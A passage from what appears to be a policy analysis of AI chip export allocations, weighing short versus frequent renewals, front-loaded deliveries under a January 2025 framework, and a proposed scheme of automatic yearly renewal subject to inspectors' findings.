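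Short-term allocations make it easier to cut a member off, because the supplier can simply let them expire. They also make it harder for a member to stockpile chips before it breaks the rules. But the supplier has less leverage if it delivers most of the chips early. Under the January 2025 framework, the cumulative ceiling for a company with special status would have been about 100,000 H100s in the first year, 270,000 in the second and 320,000 in the third, according to CSIS. Less than a sixth of the total would have been left for the last year, so the company would have had little reason to fear losing it. The IMF has the same problem when it pays out most of a loan early.

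Very short allocations create a different problem, because each renewal is another chance for the supplier to refuse for reasons unrelated to the rules. Suppose that chance is 3 per cent. With one renewal a year, *a* is 0.03 and the member in the example complies. With four, the chance of at least one refusal rises to about 11 per cent, and the member breaches. Each renewal would also let the supplier make new demands. Investors might hesitate to pay for a data centre that needed new permission every three months.

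A combination would probably work better than any of these rules alone. Members could receive roughly equal yearly allocations that renew automatically unless inspectors report a breach. A majority could overturn the inspectors' finding. The supplier would have to give up the power to cut members off for other reasons. That may be the hardest part to negotiate, because American regulations now let BIS revoke any export licence without notice.
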